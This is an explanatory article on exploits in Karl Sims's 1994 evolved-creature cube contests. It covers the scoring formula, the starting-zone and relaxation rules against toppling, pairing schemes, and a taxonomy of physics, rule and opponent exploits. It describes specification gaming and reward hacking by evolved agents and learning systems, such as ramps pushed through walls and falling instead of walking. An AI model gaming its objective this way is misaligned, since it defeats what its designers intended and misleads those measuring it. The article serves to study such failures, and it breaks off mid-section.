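# Exploits in Karl Sims's 1994 Cube Contests Between Evolved Virtual Creatures

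## What Sims built in 1994 and what counts as an exploit

In 1994 Karl Sims published two papers about virtual creatures, each a simulated body of jointed rigid blocks with a control network that drives the joints. Sims evolved both the bodies and the networks instead of designing them. Over dozens of generations, a computer kept the creatures that scored well at a task and made altered copies of them.

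Sims was then artist-in-residence at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer manufacturer. He had MIT degrees in life sciences and computer graphics. The company's Connection Machine CM-5 made the work practical because each test of a creature needed its own physical simulation, and the machine could run many at once.

"Evolving Virtual Creatures" appeared in July 1994 in the proceedings of SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. It reports single-creature runs, in which a creature alone in its simulated world earns a score for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. "Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition" appeared the same year in the proceedings of the Artificial Life IV conference. It reports the cube contest, an eight-second match in which two creatures compete for control of one cube. The contest paper also came out in the journal *Artificial Life*, and some later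 work, such as *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), cites that version.

People often confuse the two papers, which share a creature design, a genetic scheme and a good deal of wording. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) adds to the confusion by showing swimmers, jumpers, light-followers and cube competitors together in four minutes, under nearly the same title as the SIGGRAPH paper. On his web page for the video, Sims also mentions outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating", but he does not say there which task the cheats came from. Both papers warn that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that breaks the conservation of energy in the simulation. Because both contain this warning, its presence in the contest paper is no evidence that such a bug ever decided a cube contest.

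The best-known cheating stories come from the single-creature runs, which had no opponent and no cube. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that Sims co-authored, describes creatures that fell over instead of walking and others that twitched through water at unrealistic speed.

### How the breeding works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that starts with a population of random candidates. A fitness function scores each candidate's behaviour. The program discards the low scorers, replaces them with copies of the survivors that have small random changes, or mutations, and then repeats the cycle. Most mutations do nothing useful, but selection keeps the few that raise the score, so improvements accumulate over many rounds.

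Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder mates the fastest animals, and give the example of a legged robot whose score is the distance it walks before it falls. A breeder watching the horses would notice one that won its races by a trick, but the program selects on the score alone, so it cannot detect an exploit.

Sims's single-creature runs used fixed scores of this kind:

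- For swimming, he measured speed through simulated water.
- For walking, he measured speed over the ground and ignored vertical motion.
- For jumping, he took the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached, or alternatively its average height.
- For following, he averaged the creature's speed toward a light over several trials with the light in different places.

Some of these scores already contained precautions. The swimming score used the greatest distance from the starting point, so a creature gained little by swimming in circles. It also gave extra weight to the last part of the test, so one big push at the start was not enough to score well.

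In all these runs, a creature's score depends on that creature alone, whereas in coevolution it also depends on opponents that are evolving too. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) recounts an early example, W. D. Hillis's work on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Hillis first planned to test the networks on random lists, but decided to evolve the lists as well, scoring each one by how well it resisted sorting. The lists became harder to sort as the networks improved, and the method produced significantly better networks.

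Under coevolution, the score loses its fixed meaning. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) distinguishes objective fitness, which in principle covers all possible interactions, from subjective fitness, which a candidate earns against the particular opponents it meets. Coevolution selects on subjective fitness, which can rise without a rise in objective fitness. Populations can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last until an old one works again. They can also overspecialise against their current opponents.

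Sims deliberately accepted that drawback. He contrasted optimisation, where the measure of success stays constant, with natural evolution, where other organisms keep changing what it takes to survive. He hoped that competition would produce more complex and interesting behaviour than a fixed score would.

### How a creature grows, senses and moves

A creature's genotype is its inherited description, and its phenotype is the body and controller that grow from it. Sims's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. Each node describes a block by its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and the limits beyond which a spring force pushes the joint back. The seven joint types include a rigid attachment, a hinge and a ball joint. Each connection describes the child block's position on the parent's surface, its angle and scale,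 and whether it is a mirror image.

Growth starts at a root node and follows the connections, adding a block at every node. A connection may lead back to the node it came from, in which case a number in the node, the recursive limit, sets how many blocks the loop produces. For example, a graph might have two nodes, a body segment and a leg. The segment node has one connection to itself and two to the leg node, one of them mirrored. With a recursive limit of four for the segment, this graph grows into a chain of four segments with a pair of legs on each, or twelve blocks in total. A mutation that lengthens the leg node lengthens all eight legs. Another setting restricts a connection to the end of a chain, which makes tails and hands possible.

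Mutation changed the numbers in the graph's nodes and connections, with small changes more likely than large ones. It could also add a node, add or remove a connection, or point a connection at a different node. Sims scaled the mutation rate to the size of the graph so that a large genotype would not change too much in one generation. About 40 percent of offspring had a single parent. The rest combined two parents, either by switching from one parent's list of nodes to the other's partway through or by grafting a piece of one graph onto the other. Sims gave a score of zero to any creature with too many blocks, and to any whose blocks still overlapped after a short simulation meant to push them apart.

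The controller grows with the body, because each node of the body graph contains a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and muscles. Each copy of a leg therefore has its own copy of the leg's control circuit. Signals pass between neighbouring blocks, and a separate set of central neurons can coordinate the whole creature.

A creature has three kinds of sensor. Joint sensors measure the current angle of each joint. Contact sensors, one for each face of a block, give 1 when something touches the face and −1 otherwise, and do not distinguish the ground from another part of the same body. Light sensors give the direction of a light source relative to the block, but not its distance. The cube contest has two lights of different colours, one inside the cube and one at the opponent's centre of mass, so a creature can sense the cube and the opponent separately. Nothing casts a shadow, so it can sense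 the cube even when the opponent is lying on top of it.

Sims's "neurons" resemble the operations of a small computer program more than the units of an ordinary neural network. Each takes up to three inputs, multiplies them by weights and applies one of 23 functions, such as a sum, a comparison, a memory or an oscillator. An oscillator's output changes even when its input is constant, so a creature can paddle or crawl in a steady rhythm without sensing anything.

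The outputs act as forces at the joints, like simulated muscles. The maximum force at a joint is proportional to the largest cross-sectional area of the two blocks it connects, while mass grows with volume. If a creature doubles in every dimension, its muscles become four times as strong and its body eight times as heavy, so it has half the strength for its weight. The energy it can release by toppling over depends on weight times height, so it rises sixteenfold. This scaling helps explain why falling emerged as an alternative to walking.

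### Exploits and intended strategies

Writers on these creatures tend to use "cheating" for several things that need different evidence. Four categories cover the cases.

A *physics exploit* is a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator computes motion wrongly, so its advantage disappears if the programmers correct the simulator. For example, someone playing a racing game might steer into the corner of a wall at an odd angle so that faulty collision code throws the car over the finish line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which two teams of learning programs played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

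A *rule exploit* is physically valid and scores well but defeats what the rule was meant to reward, so correcting the simulator doesn't prevent it. Barbados used one in a Caribbean Cup football qualifier against Grenada in January 1994. Barbados had to win by two goals to qualify ahead of Grenada, and the organisers had decided that the first goal in extra time would end the match and count double. Leading 2–1 near the end of normal time, Barbados deliberately scored an own goal to force extra time, then won 4–2. The creatures that fell over instead of walking were also using a rule exploit, since a tall body really does pick up speed as it falls. Lehman and colleagues therefore list them under misspecified fitness functions, and put the twitching swimmers in a separate group of cases that exposed software bugs.

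An *opponent exploit* wins by using a weakness of one particular opponent, as when a chess player knows that a rival always falls for the same opening trap. You can detect one by changing the opponent. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Digital Red Queen* with Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. They used a language model to write and mutate programs, evolved each one against a single opponent, and then tested them against 294 human-written programs. For 283 of these, at least one evolved program could win or draw, but any single evolved program beat only about 28 percent of the 294. Each had mostly learned how to beat its training opponent. The programs became more general when they were evolved against a growing list of past winners instead.

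The remaining category is the *intended strategy*, a way of winning that the designer had in mind or would have welcomed, like running faster to win a sprint. Rerunning the simulation cannot identify one, because the definition depends on what the designer wanted.

### Specification gaming

The usual technical term for this kind of cheating is specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework but learns nothing. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, apply the term to current AI systems when an action scores highly but the developers or users did not intend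 it. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" as a synonym.

Rule exploits are plainly specification gaming. Physics exploits count too, at least as Krakovna and colleagues use the term, because their idea of the specification includes the simulated world as well as the score. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They consider the bug less important than the designer's false assumption about how the simulator behaves.

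Opponent exploits don't fit the term "specification gaming" well. The literal objective of a contest is to beat the opponent, and a designer who sets up a contest usually wants exactly that. An opponent exploit is specification gaming only if the designer wanted general skill and used a few opponents to test for it. Sims hoped for complex and interesting behaviour, which suggests slightly that he wanted more than wins, but not enough to classify every win that relies on a particular opponent's weakness as specification gaming.

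### Why a contest blurs the categories

Physics exploits are in principle the easiest to identify, because someone with the program can rerun the match with more accurate physics and see whether the behaviour still works. The other three categories obey the simulated physics and raise the same score, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

In a single-creature run, the name of the task helps to identify exploits, since nearly everyone agrees that falling over is not walking. "Control of a cube" is much looser, and the contest score rises both when a creature gets closer to the cube and when its opponent ends up further away. Suppose a creature ignores the cube for most of the match and shoves its rival across the floor. That could be a rule exploit if the designer wanted creatures to go and get the cube, or an opponent exploit if it works only on rivals that tip over easily. It could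 also be good play, since the score rewards keeping the other creature away. A video of one match would look the same in all three cases. Matches against other opponents can show how narrow the trick is, but not what Sims wanted.

A 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin shows that the labels can overlap. The students' programs played five-in-a-row on a board of unlimited size. One program, which its author had evolved, won many games by placing a piece very far from all the others. According to Lehman and colleagues, the opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the new piece, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. This looks like a rule exploit, because the rules put no limit on distance. It is also an opponent exploit, because it depended entirely on how the opponents stored the board. Lehman and colleagues group it with software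 bugs.

Sometimes the label depends on how the researchers fixed the problem. In the first version of the hide-and-seek experiment, the arena had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues, who sort their cases into flawed scores and flawed environments, admit that this one could have gone in either group and call the boundary fuzzy. They say they would have classified another case, from the strategy game StarCraft II, differently if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty instead of a change to the game world.

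Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from exploits to welcome surprises, and say they have no objective way to draw a line between the two. At one end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another but earned its reward by flipping the block over. At the other is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players and proved pivotal to the game.

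The main evidence of what Sims intended for the cube contest is his own words and rules, and there is little of it. He judged the outcomes by eye, according to how interesting they were. He explicitly singled out one way of winning as unwanted, falling over onto the cube, and wrote starting rules to discourage it.

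## The contest rules and the defence against falling over

In the contest paper, Sims specifies where the creatures start, how long they have, and what the program measures at the end, but he never defines "control" of the cube in words. Each rule stands in for something a person might mean by controlling an object, and each leaves creatures ways to score well without doing that thing.

### From placement to the final measurement

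The cube started at the centre of a flat ground plane, with one creature on each side. Sims turned the second creature by 180 degrees, so that the cube lay in the same direction relative to a creature's body whichever side it started on. This kept the two sides equal, but it also let a creature reach the cube without sensing it, by crawling steadily in the right direction. Varying the light's position ruled this out in the light-following runs, but in the contest the cube stayed at the centre unless a creature moved it.

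When the match starts, the program switches on both control networks and simulates the two bodies, the cube and the ground together for eight seconds. It divides the match into 240 frames, each a thirtieth of a second long. Each frame typically takes one to five physics steps, and the control networks update twice per step, so each network runs at least 480 times in a match. This gives a creature many chances to react to its opponent, but the rules don't require it to.

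The match ends early if neither creature moves for a full second. Sims added this rule to save computing time, because simulating the matches took far more computation than any other part of the process. The rule rarely changes the result, since two bodies at rest tend to stay at rest. An exception could be a creature with a slow internal rhythm that lies still for three seconds and then strikes. If its opponent also lay still, the match would end before it moved.

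The program also saved time by breaking off the slowest few matches at the end of each generation and giving those creatures a score of zero. Some matches took longer to compute than others, depending on how complex the creatures were and how they tried to move, and waiting for the slowest would have left some of the CM-5's processors idle. A creature could therefore hold the cube firmly and still leave no offspring because its movements were slow to simulate. Sims does not report how often this happened. In the single-creature runs, he instead started the next generation without waiting and left the unfinished tests out of that round of breeding.

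Only the final positions count toward the score. A creature that holds the cube for seven seconds and loses it in the eighth gets no credit for holding it. A single measurement at the end can't distinguish lasting control from a lucky touch. The score also doesn't depend on who moved the cube, so a creature that does nothing can benefit when its opponent knocks the cube into it.

### Measuring distance to the cube

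The program measures a creature's distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on the creature's surface, and uses this as a proxy for reaching the cube. The tip of a long arm barely touching a face of the cube therefore gives the same distance as a heavy trunk pressed against the same spot, although only the trunk might be able to hold the cube in place.

Because the measurement runs to the cube's centre, a creature outside the cube can't reduce its distance to zero. If the cube is two units wide, a creature touching the middle of a face is 1 unit from the centre, one touching the middle of an edge is about 1.41 units away, and one touching a corner is about 1.73 units away. Two creatures touching the cube can therefore get different distances even if neither has a better hold.

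If both creatures end up touching the cube, Sims writes, the winner is the one that surrounds it the most. The program approximates this by checking whether a creature is touching the cube on the side opposite its own centre of mass. If so, it reduces that creature's distance further. The program measures distance from the cube's centre, so a creature touching the cube still has a positive distance to reduce.

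Touching the far side of the cube is a reasonable but imperfect sign that a creature has wrapped around it. A creature with one thin arm hooked over the top can touch the far face without enclosing the cube. A creature that grips the cube between two arms, on the left and right faces, may have a much better hold without touching the far face. If a creature lies directly on top of the cube, the side opposite its centre of mass is the underside, which rests on the ground. Sims gives neither the size of the reduction nor the method for deciding which side counts, so it is impossible to tell how much any of these cases mattered.

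Two later studies measured distance from other points on the body. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon rebuilt the contest with their own simulated creatures and measured from the centre of the closest block. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, they used another version of the contest and measured from the centre of the root block, from which the rest of the body grows.

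How distance is measured matters for a creature that reaches with an arm. Suppose the arm is a single block four units long, attached end to end to a root block two units long, and its tip touches a face of the two-unit cube. The creature is 1 unit from the cube's centre by Sims's method, 3 units if measured from the centre of the closest block, and 6 units if measured from the centre of the root block. Sims's method gives full credit for reach, while the root-block method mainly rewards bringing the root block to the cube.

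### The scoring formula

Let d₁ and d₂ be the final distances of the two creatures, after any reduction for touching the far side. The first creature's score is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second creature's score, f₂, is the same expression with d₁ and d₂ exchanged. The 1 at the front equals (d₁ + d₂) / (d₁ + d₂). Adding the two fractions cancels d₁ from the top and leaves

f₁ = 2d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

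The score depends only on the ratio d₂/d₁, as dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by d₁ shows. If the distances are equal, each creature scores 1. The two scores always add up to 2, so a creature can raise its score only by lowering its opponent's.

Suppose the first creature finishes 1 unit from the cube's centre and its opponent finishes 3 units away. The scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The first creature would have scored 1.8 if it had driven its opponent out to 9 units, or if it had left the opponent at 3 and closed its own distance to 1/3. In both cases the opponent is nine times as far from the centre as the winner, and the formula doesn't distinguish between approaching the cube and keeping a rival off it.

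The score depends only on the creatures' relative distances from the cube. Distances of 10 and 30 give the same scores, 1.5 and 0.5, as distances of 1 and 3. A creature can therefore win clearly without getting near the cube, and a high score alone is not evidence that it controlled the cube. Scoring relative distance is useful early in a run, when few creatures can reach the cube but some must still be selected over others.

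The formula treats the two routes to 1.8 equally, but the cube's solid body blocks one of them. If the cube is two units wide, a creature can't get its distance from the centre below 1 unit without the far-side reduction. A creature already touching the middle of a face can therefore improve its score only by earning that reduction or by increasing its opponent's distance, either by shoving the opponent away or by taking the cube somewhere else. Once both creatures can reach the cube, the scoring strongly rewards interfering with the opponent.

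The formula also gives a losing creature a particular reason to interfere with its opponent. When the two creatures are 1 and 3 units from the cube, the leader gains about 0.038 points by moving a tenth of a unit closer, but only about 0.012 by pushing its opponent a tenth of a unit further out. The trailing creature gains about 0.013 by moving the same distance closer and about 0.037 by pushing the leader the same distance away. For small movements, the ratio of the two gains equals the ratio of the distances, so a creature that is far behind gains more by pushing the leader away than by approaching the cube, if it can do either.

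Miconi and Channon subtracted the distances instead in the version that measures from the root block, which changes these incentives. With distances of 1 and 3, the first creature leads by 2. Closing to 1/3 extends the lead to about 2.7, while driving the opponent out to 9 extends it to 8. Each extra unit the opponent is pushed away adds the same amount under subtraction, but less and less under Sims's ratio. With the winner at 1 unit, Sims's ratio gives a score of 1.9 when the opponent is at 19 and 1.98 when it is at 99.

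### Why Sims scored the margin

Sims scored the margin of victory rather than just recording who won because he wanted selection to favour creatures that won by as much as possible. In each generation he kept about the top fifth of a population of typically 300, and each survivor had offspring in proportion to its score. A survivor that scored 1.8 therefore had about 20 percent more offspring than one that scored 1.5.

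The margin also keeps evolution going when one side always loses. Miconi and Channon saw evolution stall this way in early experiments with two species, using an algorithm that removes a creature from the population after a set number of defeats. They counted a defeat whenever a creature lost to a member of the other species. One species would find a fairly effective way of playing while the other was still clumsy, and would soon win every match between them. All members of the losing species then had equally bad records, so the algorithm could not select among them and the species changed only by random drift, a problem researchers call disengagement.

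When Miconi and Channon tried Sims's method on similar tasks, it did not suffer from disengagement. They attribute this to the combination of graded scores and competition for survival among members of the same species that have faced the same opponent. Suppose the opponent finishes 1 unit from the cube's centre against three different challengers, which finish at 4, 6 and 9 units. All three lose, but they score 0.40, 0.29 and 0.20, and the closest is the most likely to breed. Miconi and Channon fixed their own algorithm in a similar way. They set two members of one species against the same opponent and counted a defeat for whichever of the two scored lower.

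A behaviour can spread through a species without ever winning a match, as long as it loses by less than the alternatives do. Its survival over many generations is therefore weak evidence that it gave a creature control of the cube.

### Why falling is tempting

Under these rules, a very simple creature could do well by being tall and tipping over onto the cube. Falling is fast and takes almost no control. On Earth, a one-metre pole that starts about six degrees from vertical takes roughly 0.9 seconds to hit the ground, and a four-metre pole takes about twice as long. Crawling the same distance requires a body and a control network that work together, which may take evolution many generations to find.

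Falling is especially effective because the distance measurement counts the tip of a fallen column as much as its base. If a column of height 4 stands 5 units from the cube's centre and falls toward it, its nearest point ends up 1 unit from the centre. The version with the closest block would measure from the middle of the column, giving a distance of 3.

The "inelegant strategy of simply falling over onto the cube", as Sims calls it, is a rule exploit, like falling over in the walking runs. He objects to the manner of winning. A body lying across the cube might obstruct the opponent quite well, so the strategy could satisfy part of what "control" suggests. To exclude it, Sims changed the starting conditions rather than the score, with one rule about where creatures stand and another about their starting pose.

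### The starting zone

An imaginary plane on each side of the cube determines how close each creature can start. Each plane meets the ground some distance from the cube and slants upward, away from it. The program wedges each creature under the slope until it touches both the ground and the plane, so a flat creature can start near the line where they meet, but a tall one has to start further back. The planes only affect placement. Once the match begins, the simulation contains just the creatures, the cube and the ground.

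Whether this cancels the advantage of height depends on the angle of the slope. Sims calls the plane "diagonal" but doesn't give its angle. Miconi and Channon used 45 degrees in their version and describe the arrangement as following Sims. The calculation below is therefore only illustrative. It treats the cube as a point on the ground and the creature as a thin, rigid column that pivots on its foot.

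Let D be the distance from the cube's centre to the line where the plane meets the ground, and let a be the angle between the plane and the ground. At height H, the plane is H cot a further from the cube than it is at ground level. (The cotangent, cot a, is the horizontal distance that a slope covers for each unit it rises.) A column of height H touches the plane with its top, so its foot stands at a distance of D + H cot a. When it falls toward the cube, its tip lands a distance H in front of its foot, at

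D + H cot a − H = D + H(cot a − 1)

At 45 degrees, cot a equals 1, so a column's tip lands at D whatever its height, which is where a flat creature would have started. A taller column lands further from the cube at smaller angles, where cot a is greater than 1, and closer at larger angles. At 60 degrees, cot a is about 0.58, so each extra unit of height brings the tip about 0.42 units closer, and a column about 2.4D tall reaches the cube's centre.

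The table shows the formula's results for a column of height D. Its opponent lies flat at the edge of its own starting zone, at distance D, and never moves.

| Angle of the plane | Column's distance at the start | Column's score if it stays upright | Distance of its tip after falling | Column's score after falling | Height needed to reach the cube's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.73D | 0.54 | 1.73D | 0.73 | No height is enough |
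| 45° | 2.00D | 0.67 | 1.00D | 1.00 | No height is enough |
| 60° | 1.58D | 0.78 | 0.58D | 1.27 | 2.4D |
| 75° | 1.27D | 0.88 | 0.27D | 1.58 | 1.4D |

At 45 degrees the column starts at a clear disadvantage, and falling over only brings it to a tie. The same fall takes it from losing to winning if the angle is 60 degrees. If Miconi and Channon's angle matches the original, the starting zone removed the whole benefit of a simple fall. If Sims's plane was much steeper, the zone only raised the height a creature needed to benefit from falling.

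A real body could reach less far or farther than this idealised column. A foot on slippery ground slides backward as the column falls, and with no friction the tip lands only half the column's height in front of where the foot stood. Height would then bring no benefit even at 60 degrees. A body that keeps rolling can reach farther than the formula allows, and Lehman and colleagues report that some of the falling creatures in the walking runs turned somersaults. If a column could turn end over end once more after landing, it would cover another length H. At 45 degrees its leading end would then reach a distance of D − H, so a column of height D could get to the cube. A passive column would lack the energy for this, but a creature with muscles might manage it.

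The plane penalises a creature's height at placement, but it also leaves unpenalised any length that the creature keeps low at the start. For example, a flat creature could have a hinge at its front edge and a long arm folded back over its body. It fits under the plane at a distance of about D because nothing near its front is tall. When the match starts, it swings the arm up and over, and the tip lands at D minus the length of the arm. The arm swings through a larger arc than a falling column does, but the creature's own muscles have to lift it first.

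### Letting the body settle

The other rule deals with the energy stored in a creature's starting pose. Before the program places a creature in the starting zone, it lets gravity act on the body until the body is stable, a step called relaxation. A tower of blocks with loose hinges collapses into a heap, and the program then measures the heap against the slanted plane. If the program placed the tower first and let it settle afterwards, the tower could collapse past the plane and gain ground before the match began.

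A creature can still fall after relaxation, because a stable pose need not be the lowest possible one. For example, a single block 10 units tall and 2 units wide, standing on end, has its centre of mass 5 units above the ground. To tip over, the block has to turn on its bottom edge, which first raises the centre of mass to about 5.1 units. Gravity alone can't do that, so the block stays upright when it settles. A push past that point lets the centre of mass fall to 1 unit, 4 units below where it began, which releases about forty times as much energy as the push supplied.

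A small leg near the base could provide that push once the match starts. Relaxation alone would not stop such a creature, because it only removes falls that would happen without any effort. The slanted plane would counter this strategy by moving the creature farther back the taller it was.

Sims used a similar settling step in the walking runs, where a fall could earn a high score for speed. He simulated each creature without friction or muscle forces until the height of its centre of mass reached a stable minimum, then began the test. Without friction, the feet of a body shaped like an open stepladder slide apart and it drops, unless the limits of its joints hold it up. In his description of the cube contest, Sims mentions gravity but does not say whether he removed friction, so such a body might have collapsed before a walking test but stayed standing before a cube match.

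A delay in scoring can serve much the same purpose in a walking task. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon scored creatures by the distance they covered in one direction. They worried that a creature might fall down and use "its sheer length" to score well, so they left the first 12.5 of each test's 100 simulated seconds unscored to give the creature time to finish falling.

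Ignoring the opening seconds would have achieved nothing in the cube contest. A walker that falls over stops gaining distance, so the delay removes its early burst from the score. But a creature that falls onto the cube is still there when the program takes its only measurement. Because the score depends on where a creature ends up, regardless of how it got there, the contest needed a rule about the starting position.

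### What Sims reports about toppling

Sims presents both rules as precautions in the contest paper. He writes that the starting zone "helps prevent" creatures from falling onto the cube, and that relaxation further discourages strategies based only on potential energy. He does not say that toppling creatures had evolved in the contest. He also describes no run without the slanted plane and gives no count of toppling creatures before or after he introduced it.

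This wording fits several explanations of how the rules came about. Sims may have added them after watching early cube contestants topple. He may have seen the problem in the walking runs and guarded against it in advance. Or he may have noticed, while choosing a score based on the nearest point of the body, that a tall creature could exploit such a score.

The two 1994 papers help somewhat in choosing between these. In the SIGGRAPH paper, Sims lists competition between creatures among his ideas for future work. In the contest paper, he says he had used a different version of the same system to evolve swimming, walking and following. This suggests that at least some of the walking runs came first, and Lehman and colleagues confirm that toppling evolved in those. Sims therefore probably knew about the problem when he designed the contest, and he could have carried relaxation over from the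 earlier project.

The slanted plane is harder to explain as a simple carry-over from the walking runs, because Sims describes nothing like it there. He may have added this second rule because relaxation had failed in trial matches, but a careful designer could also have foreseen the need for it by considering the block that stands on end. The plane's existence therefore does not settle whether anyone ever saw a creature topple onto the cube.

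The walking runs also don't show whether creatures toppled onto the cube in the contest. On the web page for his video, Sims describes the creatures as the results of many independent simulations, with competing for the cube as one of several separate tasks. A toppling walker shows that his system could produce such bodies when speed was the goal, which only makes toppling in the contest plausible. Later writers who say that tall creatures won the cube by falling on it are adding a claim that is not in the contest paper.

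Sims reports that, with both rules in place, some creatures still evolved to reach out while falling forward and land on top of the cube. They used their muscles as well as their weight, so his complaint about strategies that rely on potential energy alone does not apply to them. He lists this behaviour among the successful methods for reaching the cube, alongside crawling, rolling and walking, and does not call it inelegant.

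## The strategies reported in the 1994 paper

Sims evolved creatures to compete for the cube in many independent runs. Most runs began with random genotypes, and a few began with creatures saved from earlier runs. In a typical population of 300, about 60 creatures survived each generation, and their offspring filled the remaining places. A run of 100 generations took roughly four hours on a CM-5 with 32 processors.

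In some runs all the creatures belonged to one species, so they competed and bred with each other. Most runs had two species, which bred separately, and each creature competed only against members of the other species. Sims kept the size of each species constant, so even a species that lost every match could keep evolving.

### Who plays whom

A creature's score depends on its opponent, so a poor creature can survive by meeting an even poorer one. All-versus-all pairing removes this luck by matching every creature against every other and selecting which ones breed by their average scores. But N creatures then need N(N − 1)/2 matches per generation, or 44,850 for a population of 300, which was too many for Sims to simulate.

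The table compares the schemes Sims considered, for a single species of 300 creatures. The times are estimates based on the assumptions that his four-hour figure is for all-versus-best and that twice as many matches take twice as long.

| Pairing scheme | Matches per generation | Time for 100 generations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-versus-all | 44,850 | 25 days | Far too slow |
| One random opponent each | 150 | 2 hours | A lucky draw can matter more than ability |
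| Several random opponents each (here five) | 750 | 10 hours | Some luck remains, and the cost rises |
| Knockout tournament | 299 | 4 hours | Half the creatures go out after one match with a random opponent |
| All-versus-best | 299 | 4 hours | The opponent's strategy can change suddenly between generations |

All-versus-best takes no more computation than a tournament and is fairer, because every creature faces the same opponent, one that did well in the previous generation. With two species, that opponent is the top scorer from the other species.

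Sims tried several of these schemes, with one species and with two. He had no overall measure of success to compare them, so he judged the results by eye. All-versus-best gave the most "interesting" results, and runs with two species tended to produce more interesting interactions than runs with one. He used all-versus-best for the runs he reported.

The all-versus-best format increased the reward for exploiting a particular opponent. Suppose one creature plays soundly and scores 1.2 against anybody, while another has a trick that scores 1.8 against the current champion and only 0.6 against everyone else. Under all-versus-best, the creature with the trick scores 1.8 and has 50 percent more offspring than the sound player. If it had to meet 150 opponents, including the champion, it would average about 0.61 and might not survive. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon report that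 in early runs of their rebuilt contest, simplistic creatures became champions by exploiting one weakness of the opposing champion, however badly they played otherwise.

Because the slowest simulations scored zero, selection also favoured bodies and movements that were quick to compute, a pressure unrelated to the cube. This may have kept the creatures simpler than the contest alone would have, but Sims does not compare runs with and without the cutoff.

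### What the fitness plots show

Sims plots four of the two-species runs. Each graph shows the relative fitness of the best creature in each species over 100 generations, on the contest's scale from 0 to 2. In one run, one species became successful fairly quickly and the other never evolved an effective way to counter it. The other three runs had more interaction between the species.

Some species evolved a fairly successful strategy within 10 or 20 generations, while others took many generations to reach the cube at all. The lead changed hands many times in some runs, but in others one species stayed ahead despite temporary challenges from its rival.

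The one-sided run has several possible explanations. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) point out in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that one side may win an arms race outright because no counter to its strategy is available. Or a counter may exist, but disengagement keeps the losing side from finding it. Sims's graded scores protect against disengagement, so the losing species probably remained under selection. It may have needed more than 100 generations, or a change of body too large to evolve in small steps. Sims does not say what strategy the winners used, so we can't tell from the graph whether they had an exploit or were just good at grabbing the cube.

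A rising line on such a graph does not necessarily show improvement, because each point comes from a match against a different opponent. Cartlidge and Bullock consider such plots "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress. They illustrate the problem with two populations that play rock–paper–scissors. When one population plays mostly paper, scissors spreads in the other, which then favors rock in the first. Each population keeps adapting to its current opponents but might not be able to beat its own ancestors.

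Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between local progress against current competitors, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against new ones. They report that cycling is the most common outcome of competitive coevolution. Sims's graphs show at most local progress, so the runs in which the lead kept changing could have been escalating races, cycles, or a mix of both.

Sims writes that some counter-strategies "permanently defeated" the original strategy, so the losing species had to evolve something new to regain the lead. This sounds like escalation, but he does not say whether he replayed old champions against new ones to check.

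Miconi and Channon tested champions against opponents sampled from across the run in another version of the contest, with runs of 500 generations. In one run, a champion from about generation 110 could beat every sampled opponent. Its own species soon replaced it with a specialist that did even better against the current opponent. The opposing species then took the lead with a counter-strategy that the old champion could have beaten. A change of lead on one of Sims's graphs may therefore mean that the new leader improved or that the old leader lost a good strategy.

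### Reaching the cube

The creatures reached the cube in several ways. Some crawled like inchworms, some rolled, and a few evolved leg-like limbs and walked. Others stayed roughly in place and extended their arms onto the cube. Sims describes in detail one creature made of three blocks, which tumbles over the ground, using two of the blocks as arms.

All of these are intended strategies, including the long arm, which gets full credit for touching the cube without holding it. Reaching for an object is an ordinary way to take control of it, and the rules give extra credit to a creature that also wraps around the cube. An arm that only brushed the cube as time ran out would be a better candidate for a rule exploit, but Sims reports no such case.

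The creatures that reached out while falling forward onto the cube are a borderline case, since gravity provided part of their forward motion. How much the fall helped depends on the angle of the slanted plane that set their starting distance. If the plane rises at 45 degrees, a thin column 3 units tall with a 2-unit arm folded against its back would fall just far enough for its tip to land where a flat creature would have started. Extending the arm during the fall would bring it 2 units closer to the cube, which is its entire advantage over the flat creature. At 60 degrees, the fall itself would gain about 1.3 units and the arm would add another 2.

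Without the angle of Sims's plane, nobody can do this calculation for his creatures. Replaying a contest would settle the question more directly, with the creature free to tip over but the muscles that extend its arms switched off. If it still won, it would be reasonable to call the strategy a rule exploit. If it stopped short of the cube, the fall would be no more suspicious than any other lunge for the cube.

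### Shoving, pinning and jabbing

Sims thought the most interesting results often came from runs in which both species could reach the cube and then evolved ways to counter each other. Some creatures pushed their opponents away, some moved the cube and followed it, and others covered it. The contest paper has pictures of twelve evolved competitors or pairs of competitors, and Sims briefly describes the behaviour in ten of them.

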